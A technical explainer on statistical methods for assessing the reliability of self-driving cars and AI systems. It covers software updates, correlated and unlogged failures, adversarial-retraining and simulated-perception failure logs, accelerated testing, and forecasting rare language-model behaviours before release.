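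The serious-injury figures suggest a reduction of about twentyfold. That does not support a belief in a hundredfold reduction, but it could justify the 90% for a tenfold one, which would need only 152 million clean miles. The three serious crashes and the record of deaths come from the same driving, though, so an assessor who uses those miles both to form the prior and to test it counts them twice. The assessor can avoid this by basing the prior on the record up to a set date and testing it only on later miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would cover 152 million miles in about nine months.

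## Software updates, correlated failures and recording errors

Companies update their driving software often, but the crash-rate calculations above treat all the miles as if the car had never changed. Suppose that version A of a car has a long record without a death, and its maker wants to replace it with version B.

An assessor could give B full credit for A's miles or none. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, find that one or the other is often done in current practice. They object to both because full credit can make the assessor overconfident and no credit wastes evidence that was expensive to collect.

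### Believing that an update did no harm

The argument for partial credit starts from the belief that B is probably no worse than A. Regulators already accept such arguments, for example under "substantial equivalence" in American medical regulation, but these principles don't determine how much the old evidence should count.

Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao put the argument into mathematical form in 2020. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the two cases it covers: a system that replaces an older one, and a system that moves to a new environment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies the same idea to self-driving cars. The assessor states two beliefs:

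- with probability θ, A's death rate is at or below a goal ε
- with probability φ, B's death rate is no higher than A's

Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the worst prior consistent with both. When the claim is that B's death rate is below a limit p, this prior has three possible pairs of cars.

| A's death rate | B's death rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | θ + φ − 1 |
| Just above p | Just above p | 1 − θ |
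| Almost zero | Just above p | 1 − φ |

In the last pair, the update ruins an excellent car. A's clean record is strong evidence against a pair in which both cars are dangerous, but no evidence at all against a ruinous update, because an almost perfect A would have produced the same record. If A drives n_A miles and B drives n_B miles without a death, the confidence that B's rate is below p is G / (G + H), where

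G = (θ + φ − 1) × exp(−ε(n_A + n_B))

H = (1 − θ) × exp(−p(n_A + n_B)) + (1 − φ) × exp(−p·n_B)

In the table, as before, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and θ is 90%. A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that A's own rate is below p. The last column shows how many fewer miles B has to drive because of A's record.

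| Confidence that B is no worse (φ) | Miles B needs if A has no record | Miles B needs after A's 69 million | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 60 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 72 million | 40 million |
| 90% | 144 million | 117 million | 28 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 17 million |

A's miles count in full only if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. At 80% confidence, three-quarters of them are worthless. (For that case the paper gives a rounder figure of about 170 million miles.)

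The bottom row also looks paradoxical, because an assessor who ignored A and was 90% sure that B met the goal would need only 69 million miles from B, far fewer than 177 million. The figure is lower because that assessor holds a much stronger belief about B. An assessor with good evidence for that belief should use it, but ignoring A does not by itself justify the lower figure.

At 80% confidence, once A has driven about 360 million clean miles, each extra one slightly raises the number of clean miles B needs. After A has driven 10 billion, B would need 258 million, more than if A had never driven. Such a long clean record suggests that A is even better than its goal, which makes an almost perfect A followed by a very harmful update more plausible than two cars that only just meet the goal.

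A φ of 99% is hard to justify. If none of a company's last 20 updates made its cars worse, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives a 21/22 chance, or about 95%, that the next one is also harmless. Even this assumes that the company could tell whether an update had made its cars worse. Checking this from deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles per update, so in practice the company would have to rely on simulations, replays of recorded drives and more common events such as minor crashes.

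The doubts also add up with each update. If each monthly update has a 1% chance of making the car worse, then after a year the chance that the latest version is no worse than the original could be as low as 88%.

### A change of season

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and change the driving conditions. In their example, a car has driven in a city through the winter without a failure, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be there in summer. They measure exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. About 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

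Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' model adds a direct belief about the new conditions. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to support the claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The researchers find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and that more winter driving beyond that adds little.

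Their confidence levels look slightly too high. With 200 clean summer scenarios, they report 84.4% confidence if there is no winter record and 89.9% after 1,000 winter scenarios. The single-car formula from the previous section gives 82.7% for the first case. For the second, the following prior satisfies all the stated beliefs and gives 84.7%:

- 70% on a car that just meets the goal in both seasons
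- 10% on one that just misses the claim in both
- 10% on one that is perfect in winter and just misses the claim in summer
- 10% on one that always fails in winter and just meets the goal in summer

The winter record is still worth about the same, roughly 160 summer scenarios by this calculation.

The three researchers leave software updates to future work. An update is harder to assess than a change of season because weather and traffic statistics describe how summer differs from winter, while nothing comparable describes how retraining changed a neural network.

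### Confidence bootstrapping

B has to collect its own miles, and other road users share the risk while it does. Companies often limit that risk by starting with a few cars and adding more if nothing goes wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same practice for aircraft. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. The tests can't support a claim about that many flights, but they may support one about a small fleet's first six months. If those months are safe, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

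Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how large each step can be. The assessor starts with a probability P₀ that the system has no dangerous design faults and will therefore never cause an accident. If it has such faults, nothing is known about how often they cause accidents, so the calculation assumes the worst rate.

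Suppose P₀ is 92%, the system has run safely for a certain amount of use, and the company wants to run it for five times as much again. The most worrying faulty system is one that had about a 70% chance of surviving the past operation. A much worse one would probably have had an accident already, and a much better one would probably stay safe in future too. Its chance of surviving the past and the future together is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so

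P(no accident in the future period) = (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.12) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.70) = 95%

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the period that the record supports. Its length is k times the amount of past operation. The table gives the P₀ required for 95% confidence. It also gives the horizon in calendar time after one year of operation, assuming a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate.

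| Future operation as a multiple of the past (k) | P₀ required | Horizon after one year of steady production |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 82% | 5 months |
| 5 | 92% | 17 months |
| 10 | 93% | 28 months |
| 100 | 95% | 9 years |

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster than a fleet of constant size. Under steady production, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past, compared with k times for a constant fleet. A sudden expansion shortens it further. In one example with k = 5, five vehicles run safely for two years, which would support ten more years at that fleet size. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

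To support confidence in a future period a hundred times as long as the past operation, P₀ has to be almost as high as the final confidence, so the safe operation adds very little. The method works best for short steps. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80% sure that a test car is safe enough for early trials and wants 90% confidence at each step, which makes k equal to 3. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. That gives 13 vehicle-months, enough to support another 39, or just over four months with nine cars.

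Each of these steps may carry a risk of up to 10%, but the total risk is limited. If the car is safe with probability 80%, the chance of an accident over the whole trial can't be much more than 20%. This doesn't settle whether 20% is acceptable, and the people who drive near the test cars have usually had no say in it. The first step depends entirely on the developers' prior confidence, which may be too high.

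Under this method, a single accident proves that the system has a dangerous fault, so confidence falls to zero and cannot recover. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be alarming, but even acceptably safe cars will have accidents once the fleet is large enough. They consider whole-life predictions more realistic for simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines or factories, where a high P₀ is believable.

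Updates are a problem here too, because the horizon assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. If the company could prove that each update did no harm, it could keep counting the miles driven before it. Bishop and colleagues had not yet combined their method with the calculations for cases where an update is only probably harmless.

### Failures that come in bursts

All these formulas raise the chance of a safe mile to the power of the number of miles driven, which is correct only if the miles are independent. Neighbouring miles often share weather and traffic, so a car that fails in one mile of fog may well fail in the next. A failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and cause more failures.

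The Klotz model, from 1973, is a simple way to describe this. Each run (a mile, say, or a request) either succeeds or fails, and its chance of failing depends on the previous run. The model has two parameters: x, the overall probability that a run fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. For the overall probability to stay at x, a failure must follow a success with probability

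(1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

The correlation between neighbouring runs is (λ − x) / (1 − x). Runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger than x.

If one run in 10,000 fails and runs are independent, the chance of 30,000 runs without a failure is 5%. A clean record of that length would therefore normally support 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. But if λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and a new burst starts about once in 100,000 runs. The chance of 30,000 clean runs is then 74%, so the same record is only weak evidence of a lower failure rate. It still provides an upper bound on how often bursts begin, which may be enough for an operator who doesn't mind how many failures each burst contains.

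An assessor can't estimate λ from a record with no failures. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state a probability that the runs are positively dependent, and they look for the worst case as before. In their basic example, the assessor is 75% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 tests and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The table shows the confidence this supports, first assuming independence and then with a 1% belief in positive dependence.

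| Tests without a failure | Independence assumed | 1% belief in dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |

If there is a small doubt about whether test results are independent, passing more tests raises confidence in a program at first and then lowers it. In the worst case, a program's tests either all pass or all fail, so its chance of a clean record hardly changes as testing continues. A good program that fails independently once in 100,000 tests has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 in a row, so a record that long is evidence for the worst case over the good program.

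Few real programs are like this, but flawed testing can produce the same pattern. The tests may all be easy, or the procedure that checks the answers may miss failures. In either case, a longer record without failures reflects the testing more than the program. An assessor would need separate evidence to rule out these explanations, such as a check that the tests match real use.

In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, a program passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that it fails fewer than 4.7 times in 100,000. If the assessor instead gives a prior probability of only 0.35% to the tests being positively dependent, that limit rises to 1 in 10, which is too high to be useful.

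Assuming independence is safer in some other cases. If the 75% belief is that the program has no faults, confidence in the table's second case rises to 98.7% and stays there, because a faultless program would pass any number of tests. If the belief is that failures tend to be followed by successes, it makes almost no difference to the confidence drawn from a clean record.

A few failures can also help build confidence. One failure followed by a long series of successes shows that the outcomes can't all be the same, so confidence can eventually approach 100%, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. But if the assessor's belief in positive dependence is at least as strong as the prior confidence that the program meets its goal, isolated failures leave the conservative confidence at zero, however many tests follow.

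### Failures of unknown type

An assessor needs to know how a system failed as well as whether it did. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that count failures without giving their type. Its example is a safety monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard.

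A log without types can make a conservative assessment too optimistic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor makes 5,000 decisions and fails once, and the assessor is choosing between two descriptions of it:

- a good monitor, with a prior probability of 90%, that misses 99 hazards and raises 1 false alarm per million decisions
- a bad monitor, with a prior probability of 10%, that raises 1,000 false alarms per million decisions and misses nothing

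The assessor should be 99% confident that the monitor is the good one if the log records only "one failure", but 45% confident if it records "one false alarm", because the good monitor almost never raises false alarms.

Salako and Muhammad compare assessors whose beliefs differ only in how much detail they have. Each is 90% sure that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions and needs 95% confidence in a weaker limit. Not knowing the type of a failure makes no difference until the first failure occurs. If that failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows its type needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the lost confidence, while one who doesn't know the type would accept about a thousandth as many.

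The 10 trillion figure is based on a minimum probability of one in a million billion for each kind of failure. If the assessor cannot set a minimum, confidence falls to zero after one failure and never recovers. This happens because the worst-case prior includes monitors that almost never make one of the two kinds of error. Evidence from similar monitors could justify a minimum. Salako and Muhammad describe their numbers as illustrative, with no calibrated link to crashes per mile.

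When a log doesn't record failure types, they propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest answer. Two unlabelled failures could be two false alarms, two missed hazards or one of each, so the assessor would make three calculations.

Recording the type at the time is better, but it requires a rule for deciding what the monitor should have done. The company has to set this rule in advance and apply it without using the monitor's own score. Later recordings may show whether the monitor was right to allow a plan. When the monitor intervenes, however, it changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. The company then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in simulation, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

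### Failures missing from the log

The study assumes that the log contains every failure and labels each one correctly, but real logs omit some failures and contain false entries. As with disengagements, the recorded rate is the true rate times d, the share of failures recorded, plus f, the number of false entries per mile.

To correct its failure rate, an operator therefore has to measure both d and f. It can estimate f by reviewing a sample of recorded failures to see how many were real. Estimating d is harder because the missing failures are among a huge number of runs that appear successful. If one trip in 10,000 contains a failure and the log catches 80% of them, reviewers would have to examine about 50,000 trips marked as clean to find one missed failure.

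One alternative is to stage failures, on a test track or by feeding altered recordings to the system, and count how many reach the log. If 24 out of 30 do, the best estimate of d, the share of failures that are logged, is 80%, but with so few trials the 95% lower limit is only about 64%. If the staged failures are easier to notice than real ones, the estimate will be too high.

A second, separate detection method can also help. In a large American trial of connected-vehicle safety systems, researchers continuously recorded vehicle data along with video, and analysts reviewed them later. Of the failures that reviewers find, the share that also appears in the automatic log is an estimate of d, but it will be too high if both methods tend to miss the same failures.

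A log with no recorded failures needs the same correction. Two million miles of such a log would normally give a 95% upper limit of 1.5 failures per million miles. Dividing by 0.64 raises the limit to 2.3, and because d is itself uncertain, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. If misses are more common in certain conditions, such as rain or darkness, the operator needs to estimate d separately for each condition.

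The operator also has to measure the detection rate d again after an update, because weaker detection can look like reliability growth, as with the railway assistant's reviewers. For example, over the same distance and with no false entries, version A has 40 recorded failures at a d of 90%, which gives an estimated 44 actual failures, while version B has 30 at a d of 60%, which gives 50.

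## Failure logs from a retrained classifier and a simulated perception system

Missed and mislabelled failures are a smaller problem in a laboratory, where the experimenters know the right answer to every test. They can also choose conditions that make failures common enough to study. Researchers have fitted reliability models to two laboratory failure logs, one from an image classifier under attack and one from a simulated self-driving car.

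### A classifier under attack

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, used CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe the procedure. The experimenters trained a neural network on 50,000 of the pictures until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%. They then repeated three steps, for example 30 times:

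1. Alter some of the remaining 10,000 pictures to fool the network.
2. Mix altered and clean pictures, have the network classify them, and count the errors.
3. Retrain the network on the mixture.

They altered the pictures in two ways. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time, which usually increases the error more.

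The experimenters drew ε at random between 0 and 1. If pixel brightness is also scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.5 can turn a mid-grey pixel black or white. By comparison, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) made training pictures for its own CIFAR-10 classifier using ten steps of 2/255, which change a pixel by at most 0.08 in total.

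### A growth model with covariates

A count of errors per round means little without the strength of that round's attack. Faddi and colleagues therefore used growth models that include covariates, such as ε, the mix of attacks and the learning rate used in retraining. The models start from a baseline hazard h(s), the probability that a failure that has not yet occurred will occur in round s under standard conditions. The covariates x₁ to xₘ change this probability through

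g(x) = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ)

If ω is the number of failures that unlimited testing would produce, the expected number by round t is

m(t) = ω × [1 − (1 − h(1))^g(x₁) × … × (1 − h(t))^g(xₜ)]

where xₛ now stands for all the covariates in round s. Zheng and colleagues write this as a longer sum over rounds, which reduces to the same thing.

Suppose ω is 1,000 and the baseline hazard is 10% in every round, which makes the model a round-by-round version of Goel-Okumoto. The second of three rounds uses a stronger attack, with g = 2.

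| Round | g | Expected failures | Failures still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 2 | 171 | 729 |
| 3 | 1 | 73 | 656 |

Without the stronger attack, the second round would have produced 90 failures and the third 81. In this model, a strong attack causes failures to occur earlier but doesn't add to the total, which stays at 1,000.

### How well the model forecast

Faddi and colleagues tried several baseline hazards, chose covariates one at a time, and fitted each model to the first 90% of the log to predict the last 10%. They report that models with covariates described the discovery of misclassifications more accurately than models without them. The discrete Weibull and truncated logistic hazards gave the two best fits. Zheng and colleagues graph these fits but give no error figures.

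This is a fairly easy backtest. If the log has 30 rounds, the last 10% is three rounds, and errors over so few rounds look small on a plot of cumulative failures. With 1,000 failures per round, a forecast of 3,600 for the last three rounds would be 20% too high, but the predicted total of 30,600 would be only 2% above the actual total.

The forecast also needs the covariates' values for the rounds it predicts. An experimenter who sets ε in advance knows its values. Other variables in the file, such as the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) and its loss on the same mixture of pictures, are known only after the round is over. A model that uses either of these can fit the failure count very well because they measure nearly the same thing as the count, but it cannot forecast the count. With about a dozen candidate covariates and 27 rounds to fit, some could also look useful by chance.

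A different kind of model may do better even with the same covariates. A study whose abstract is listed next to *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* in the US National Science Foundation's repository compared models on two conventional software logs. A recurrent neural network reduced mean squared prediction error, relative to the covariate growth models, by a factor of 3.2 on one log and 1.1 on the other. The neural network does not estimate ω, but that may matter little for a classifier.

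### Whether retraining removes faults

Treating retraining as a repair fits ordinary software practice. *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (2023) makes retraining part of the software testing process. In Faddi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell under attack and then recovered as retraining continued.

However, both attack methods calculate the most harmful change from the network's current parameters, so after retraining they target the new version's weaknesses. *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023) describes the set-up as a min-max game, in which the attacks are meant to maximise the number of failures and retraining is meant to minimise it. Conventional software tests are not rewritten after every repair to target the new version.

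Retraining can also break answers that used to be right, as it did for the railway assistant. If the network gets 2,000 pictures wrong before retraining and 1,500 after, retraining may have fixed 500 errors and added none, or fixed 900 and added 400. A growth model fitted to the counts can't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to a team deciding whether to release the new version. The team could tell them apart by running every version on the same set of altered pictures. It would still need new attacks on each version to find new weaknesses.

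Hong and colleagues regard a learned system's training set as part of what defines its operating environment. On this view, retraining on altered pictures extends the range of conditions the network is built for. That can be worth doing even if it removes no fault that ordinary users would have met.

Failure counts may also vary more than the Poisson assumption allows. Suppose the network classifies 5,000 pictures per round and gets 40% wrong on average. The expected count is 2,000, with a Poisson standard deviation of about 45. If random differences between retrainings typically move the true error rate by two percentage points, they alone add a standard deviation of 100. The overdispersion measure φ would then be between 5 and 6.

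### What the total number of failures means

In a conventional program, a finite ω makes some sense because it has a limited number of faults and engineers remove them. A classifier, however, can misclassify new pictures for as long as people supply them. If the error rate levels off at 10% after retraining, with 5,000 pictures per round, the log gains 500 failures in every later round, without limit. A finite ω would be correct only if the error rate went to zero.

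The estimate of ω also depends on the size of the test, since doubling the number of pictures per round would about double ω for the same network. It is safer to read ω as a description of how the curve bends over the recorded rounds. Adding the constant failure rate that Bastani and Chen proposed would avoid the limit.

A companion file has a similar problem with time because it uses the index number of each misclassified picture as the failure time. Shuffling the pictures would change these times without changing the network, so a trend within a round may reflect only the order of the pictures.

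### Modelling accuracy instead

A growth model's cumulative curve can't show a loss of performance followed by a recovery very clearly. Faddi and colleagues therefore also fitted resilience models, which predict accuracy from one round to the next. If r(t) is the accuracy in round t, then

r(t) = r(t−1) + Δr(t), with Δr(t) = β₀ + β₁x₁(t) + … + βₘxₘ(t)

Harmful covariates, such as attack strength, have negative coefficients, and restorative ones have positive coefficients. The version that predicted best also included interactions, in which the effect of one covariate depends on another. For example, with p as the share of attacks that use projected gradient descent, an invented model might be

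Δr = 3 − 10ε − 6εp

in percentage points. At ε = 0.5, accuracy falls by 2 points if all the attacks use the gradient sign method and by 5 if they all use projected gradient descent. With no attack, it rises by 3.

This model doesn't assume that failures run out, and it allows the network to get worse again, so it suits a classifier better than a model with a finite ω does. But it extrapolates badly. For a network that starts at 70% accuracy and faces no attacks, it would predict accuracy above 100% in the eleventh round. Errors also accumulate if each prediction starts from the previous one. If the errors in each step are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a forecast nine rounds ahead has a standard deviation of 6 points.

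### Errors that spread between modules

The second log comes from a team led by Fenglian Pan (not the Pan of the 2026 review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). Her team simulated a car that perceives its surroundings with cameras and lidar. One module detects objects in two dimensions, another detects them in three, and a third combines their outputs to locate each object. The team studied how missed detections in the first two modules lead to localisation errors in the third.

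To find out, the team injected detection errors at times and with probabilities it chose. Zheng and colleagues list seven 20-second scenarios, with clear weather or with constant or intermittent snow, rain or fog. In one setting the team injected errors throughout, and in another only during the last ten seconds. The first ten seconds of the second setting give some idea of how the system behaves without injected errors, although the traffic may differ between the two halves.

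Ordinary Poisson models treat each module separately. Fenglian Pan's team used an event-triggering model, in which the error intensity of module m is

λₘ(t) = λₘ⁰(t) + Σₙ λₘₙ(t | errors in module n before t)

The first term is the module's own error rate, and the sum adds the effect of earlier errors in other modules. Both terms can take various mathematical forms, and the first is often a power law. The team estimated both terms for all modules together by maximum likelihood.

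For an invented two-module example, suppose the localisation module makes 0.05 errors per second on its own. Each missed detection raises this rate by 0.8 per second, and the extra rate then fades exponentially:

λ(t) = 0.05 + Σ 0.8 × exp(−2(t − tᵢ))

where the tᵢ are the times of earlier missed detections. The area under each exponential is 0.8/2, so a missed detection causes 0.4 localisation errors on average.

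If the detector misses an object at 4.0 seconds and another at 4.5, the localisation error rate at 5.0 seconds is

0.05 + 0.8 × (e⁻² + e⁻¹) = 0.45 per second

or nine times the module's own rate. Over the whole 20 seconds, the expected number of localisation errors is 1.0 from the module itself and 0.8 from the two missed detections. A constant-rate model with the same total has a rate of 0.09 per second. For the second after the later missed detection, it gives a 9% chance of a localisation error, and the event-triggering model gives 41%.

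The constant rate would still correctly predict the average number of localisation errors over a long drive if detection errors kept occurring at the same rate. It fails when someone improves the detector. Halving the missed detections would cut the localisation errors in a 20-second drive from 1.8 to 1.4, but the forecast from a separate model of the localisation module would stay the same.

Fenglian Pan's team found that their model had a lower mean absolute error than Poisson models with constant or changing rates. Zheng and colleagues reprint this result as a graph. Pan and colleagues say the separate models did worse because those models leave out the dependence between modules.

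The comparison somewhat favours the event-triggering model, because the experiment was designed to make errors spread and the separate models could not use the upstream errors. A Poisson model with the weather and the injection schedule as covariates would be a stronger baseline. The gain may also be smaller in a forecast for next month, because nobody yet knows when the missed detections will occur.

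On a real road, fog could cause errors in all three modules at once, and the model might misclassify these as errors spreading from one module to another. The simulator largely avoids this problem because the experimenters know the weather and choose when to inject errors. Fitting the model to a road log would require the weather and the time of every missed detection, but California's disengagement files record no module-level errors.

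### What accelerated tests can predict

Both experiments are forms of accelerated testing, in which engineers make failures happen sooner than they would in normal use. For hardware, the usual assumption is that stress speeds up time by a constant factor:

time to failure in normal use = A × time to failure under stress

Heat is the classic example. Under the Arrhenius equation, the rate of a chemical reaction at absolute temperature T is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy needed to start the reaction and k is Boltzmann's constant. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a component wears out about 78 times faster at 125°C than at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in an oven at 125°C represent nearly nine years of use at 55°C. This conversion works if the same reaction causes the failures at both temperatures.

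Hong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of acceleration for AI systems. The simplest increases the rate of use, for example by running a month's requests through a system in an hour. If the requests are typical of real use, the failure rate per request needs no conversion, although an hour's test won't show what happens when users or the world change over the month. The second kind makes the inputs harder, as Faddi and colleagues did, and the third makes the surroundings harsher, as with simulated snow. Predicting failures in ordinary use from these two kinds of test requires a model of how the added stress affects the failure rate.

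That link has two parts: the probability of failure at each level of stress, and how often each level occurs in use. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of ordinary pictures wrong and 60% of attacked ones. If one picture in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the overall error rate is 5.006%, and perfect protection against attacks would barely change it. But attackers who notice their 60% success rate may send many more pictures. The test result then helps with a decision about security, but the failure rate depends on how many attacked pictures they send.

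Random camera noise is easier to handle because operators can measure how much of it occurs in normal use. But testers often want strong noise to save time, and extrapolating from it to weak noise is risky. Suppose a classifier fails on 8% of pictures at noise level 0.4 and 32% at 0.8. Two formulas fit both results exactly.

| Noise level | Failure probability = 0.5 × level² | Failure probability = 0.02 × exp(3.466 × level) |
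|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 2.4% |

At the low level, which might be typical of ordinary use, the formulas differ by a factor of 19. Hardware engineers can use physics to help choose between formulas. Neural networks have no equivalent of the Arrhenius equation, so testers have to include levels close to normal use, where failures are rare and the test saves less time.

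*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* proposes a more direct link. It divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the classifier fails in each, and weights the results by the operational profile. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, far too many to divide up directly, so the method first compresses each picture with another neural network. CIFAR-10 is also a research dataset with no users, so it has no real operational profile to supply the weights and no later failures to check the result against.

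The simulated car is more promising, because its experimenters increased the number of detection errors but may not have changed the effect of each one. If a missed detection causes 0.4 localisation errors on average, and road tests show that the detector misses one object an hour, those misses should add 0.4 localisation errors an hour. The localisation module's own error rate would need a separate road measurement.

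This calculation assumes that injected errors resemble natural ones. Suppose each detector misses 1% of objects. If the misses are independent, as they might be when a program injects them separately, both detectors miss the same object 0.01% of the time. If fog or distance makes half of one detector's misses coincide with the other's, both miss the same object 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. These double misses could matter most, since the localisation module has no other source of information about the object.

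Evidence that stress tests predict field failure rates is thin. Neither log has a matching record of the same system in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues think the mechanisms found in controlled tests of AI agents need to be confirmed in the field before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. Zheng and colleagues likewise want physical tests to validate or calibrate simulated ones.

Even a ranking of systems may not carry over from one test to another. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns against assuming that a model that scores well on one kind of reliability metric will do well on others. Some techniques improved several metrics, notably adapting a pre-trained model to the task. That is some reason to expect improvements to carry over, but it doesn't provide a way to convert a score on one test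 into a score on another.

### The DR-AIR repository

Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR, a free online repository of AI reliability data, because academic researchers had little of it. Companies often keep their failure data private, and universities may lack comparable test facilities. Each dataset has its own folder with a description of its variables and origin.

| Data | What it records | Exposure |
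|---|---|---|
| Classifier under attack | Misclassified pictures and accuracy | Test rounds |
| Simulated perception system | Detection and localisation errors | Seconds of simulated driving |
| Classifiers trained on unbalanced data | Accuracy scores from 252 runs | No failure count |
| Californian disengagements | Exits from autonomous mode | Monthly miles per car |
| Californian collisions | Crashes, by company | Monthly miles per car |
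| AI incident reports | Descriptions of harm or near-harm | None |

The experiment with unbalanced data used a stress that is common in practice. It varied the proportions of three classes in the training data and compared two algorithms on test data with matching, balanced or reversed proportions. An operator can measure class proportions in real use, so this stress is easier to relate to conditions in the field than an attack is. However, the experiment scored accuracy by the area under a curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. To turn that into a failure rate, an operator would also have to set the threshold at which the classifier decides.

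DR-AIR has no degradation data, which would track gradual decline instead of separate failures. Such data might be the wear on a tyre or a classifier's monthly accuracy on new pictures. Recording only whether accuracy fell below a limit would lose most of the information about how fast it was falling. The repository also has little data on hardware failures and no field log of AI agents that records exposure.

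Pan and colleagues want researchers to link controlled tests with field repositories. For a classifier, that would mean publishing each version's stress tests together with its later errors in use, the number of images it handled and a measure of their difficulty. Analysts could then use some versions to estimate how stress-test results translate to ordinary use, and check the estimate on the next version.

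## Forecasting rare language-model behaviours before release

Stress tests make failures common enough to count, but they don't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use. A developer can instead test a language model on ordinary queries, but widely used models answer billions of queries a day, far more than a test includes. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-million chance per query of giving a dangerous answer. A test of 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing even one such answer, while a billion queries should produce about 100.

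A test of 10,000 queries without a failure also rules out very little, because the zero-failure bound still allows up to 3 failures per 10,000 queries, or 300,000 in a billion. To do better, a forecaster needs more information from each test query than whether it passed or failed.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that both passed a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, say one in a trillion and one in a thousand. Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to predict how high they will go among many more queries.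 The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)), the forecast for the worst of n queries.

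The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. If that type is Gumbel, the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink in a regular way as computation increases. The analogy is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it holds.

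Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) and the highest is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The line through these two points has a = −8.00 and b = −27.9. On such a line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor, here 6/8, or 0.75.

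| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 10 million | −1.9 | 1 in 79 |

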